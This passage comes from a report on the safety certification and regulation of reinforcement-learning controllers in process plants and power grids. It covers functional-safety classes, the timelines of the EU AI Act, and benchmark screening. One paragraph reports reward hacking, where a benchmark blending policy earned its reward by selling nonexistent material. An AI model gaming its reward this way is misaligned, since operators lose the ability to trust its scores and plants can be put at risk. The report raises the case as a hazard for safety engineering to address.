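
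The other scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known methods were sufficient when the report came out in 2024. Deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III. There is therefore no accepted way to use a Class III policy at Level C, but at Level D the ordinary standards apply whatever the class. Plants therefore have a strong reason to keep the policy separate from the protection system. One possible approach, which would be expensive, is to design the trip as though the policy would trigger it constantly, so that the safety case doesn't depend on the policy's quality.

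The report describes several risks that bear on RL in particular. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a solution that scores well but is dangerous because it violates an assumption about the real world. SafeOR-Gym's blending policy, which earned its reward by selling material that didn't exist, is a harmless example. The report also warns against random exploration by a system that is still connected to a dangerous process. It adds that continual learning undermines earlier tests, because the system's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. The cooling networks that Luo and colleagues retrained every day have this problem, which hard limits on the networks' actions partly addressed.

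TR 5469 is fairly positive about simulation. Simulators can run tests that would be too dangerous or expensive on real equipment, inject combinations of faults, and supply the true state of the plant for comparison. But the simulator also needs to be checked to ensure that it suits its purpose, can reveal faults, is coded correctly and matches reality. The last check requires physical tests. TR 5469 also favors an architecture that can tolerate a failure over improving the AI alone. For a plant, that probably means that spending money on an independent trip improves safety more than spending it on lowering a policy's constraint cost from 20 to 10.

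A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation and, unlike its predecessor, will set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, Part 1 will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. The second case fits the plants described here. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026.

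### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that use in one of these sectors doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

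The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, changed the definition of a safety component to one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's introduction, AI meant solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function, and the provider determines the purpose.

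A policy that shuts off a gas supply when pressure rises would clearly qualify as a safety component under EU law. One that schedules a district heating network to save fuel has no safety function, but it could still qualify if its failure endangers people. That may depend on the other protection in place, since a bad setpoint could burst a pipe unless a working independent trip limits the harm to a loss of heating. TR 5469 places an optimiser that raises the demand on a safety system in Level C, but under EU law its provider could argue that it is only an optimiser.

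Chemical reactors aren't on the Annex III list. Annex I provides another route for a safety component if its product is covered by certain product laws, such as those on pressure equipment, and needs an outside assessment.

None of these obligations applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. A system lawfully in service by its date is exempt from the new obligations until its design changes significantly, and it isn't clear whether retraining a policy counts as such a change. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore lack an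 official technical standard for showing that a learned controller is accurate and robust enough.

### The case for benchmarks

Clean runs prove little about rare failures, but a few runs are enough to catch a bad policy. If a policy breaks a limit in half of its runs, ten independent runs will show at least one violation 99.9% of the time. If it breaks a limit in a fifth of them, the figure is 89%. An imperfect model of a plant can also expose a bad policy, because a policy that cannot control a simplified reactor with accurate sensors and working valves is unlikely to do better on a real one.

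Screening is also quick. SafeOR-Gym's training runs on one of the batch plants took less than half an hour per algorithm. Three of SMPL's algorithms failed in every run on the stirred tank, and RL2Grid's PPO-Lagrangian could not keep even the smallest grid running reliably. On real equipment, these failures would have ruined batches or caused blackouts. Benchmarks can also reveal less obvious problems, such as SAC's temperature spike with the hotter feed in PC-Gym. An engineer who sees this in simulation can add hotter feeds to the training data or tighten the trip setting before the controller is used in the plant.

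Screening can reject good methods, as SafeOR-Gym may have done on RTNEnv if much of the cost there was unavoidable. The designers could check by running the solver's optimal plan through the environment and recording its cost. If that plan also exceeds the budget, the benchmark needs correcting before anyone uses it to reject an algorithm.
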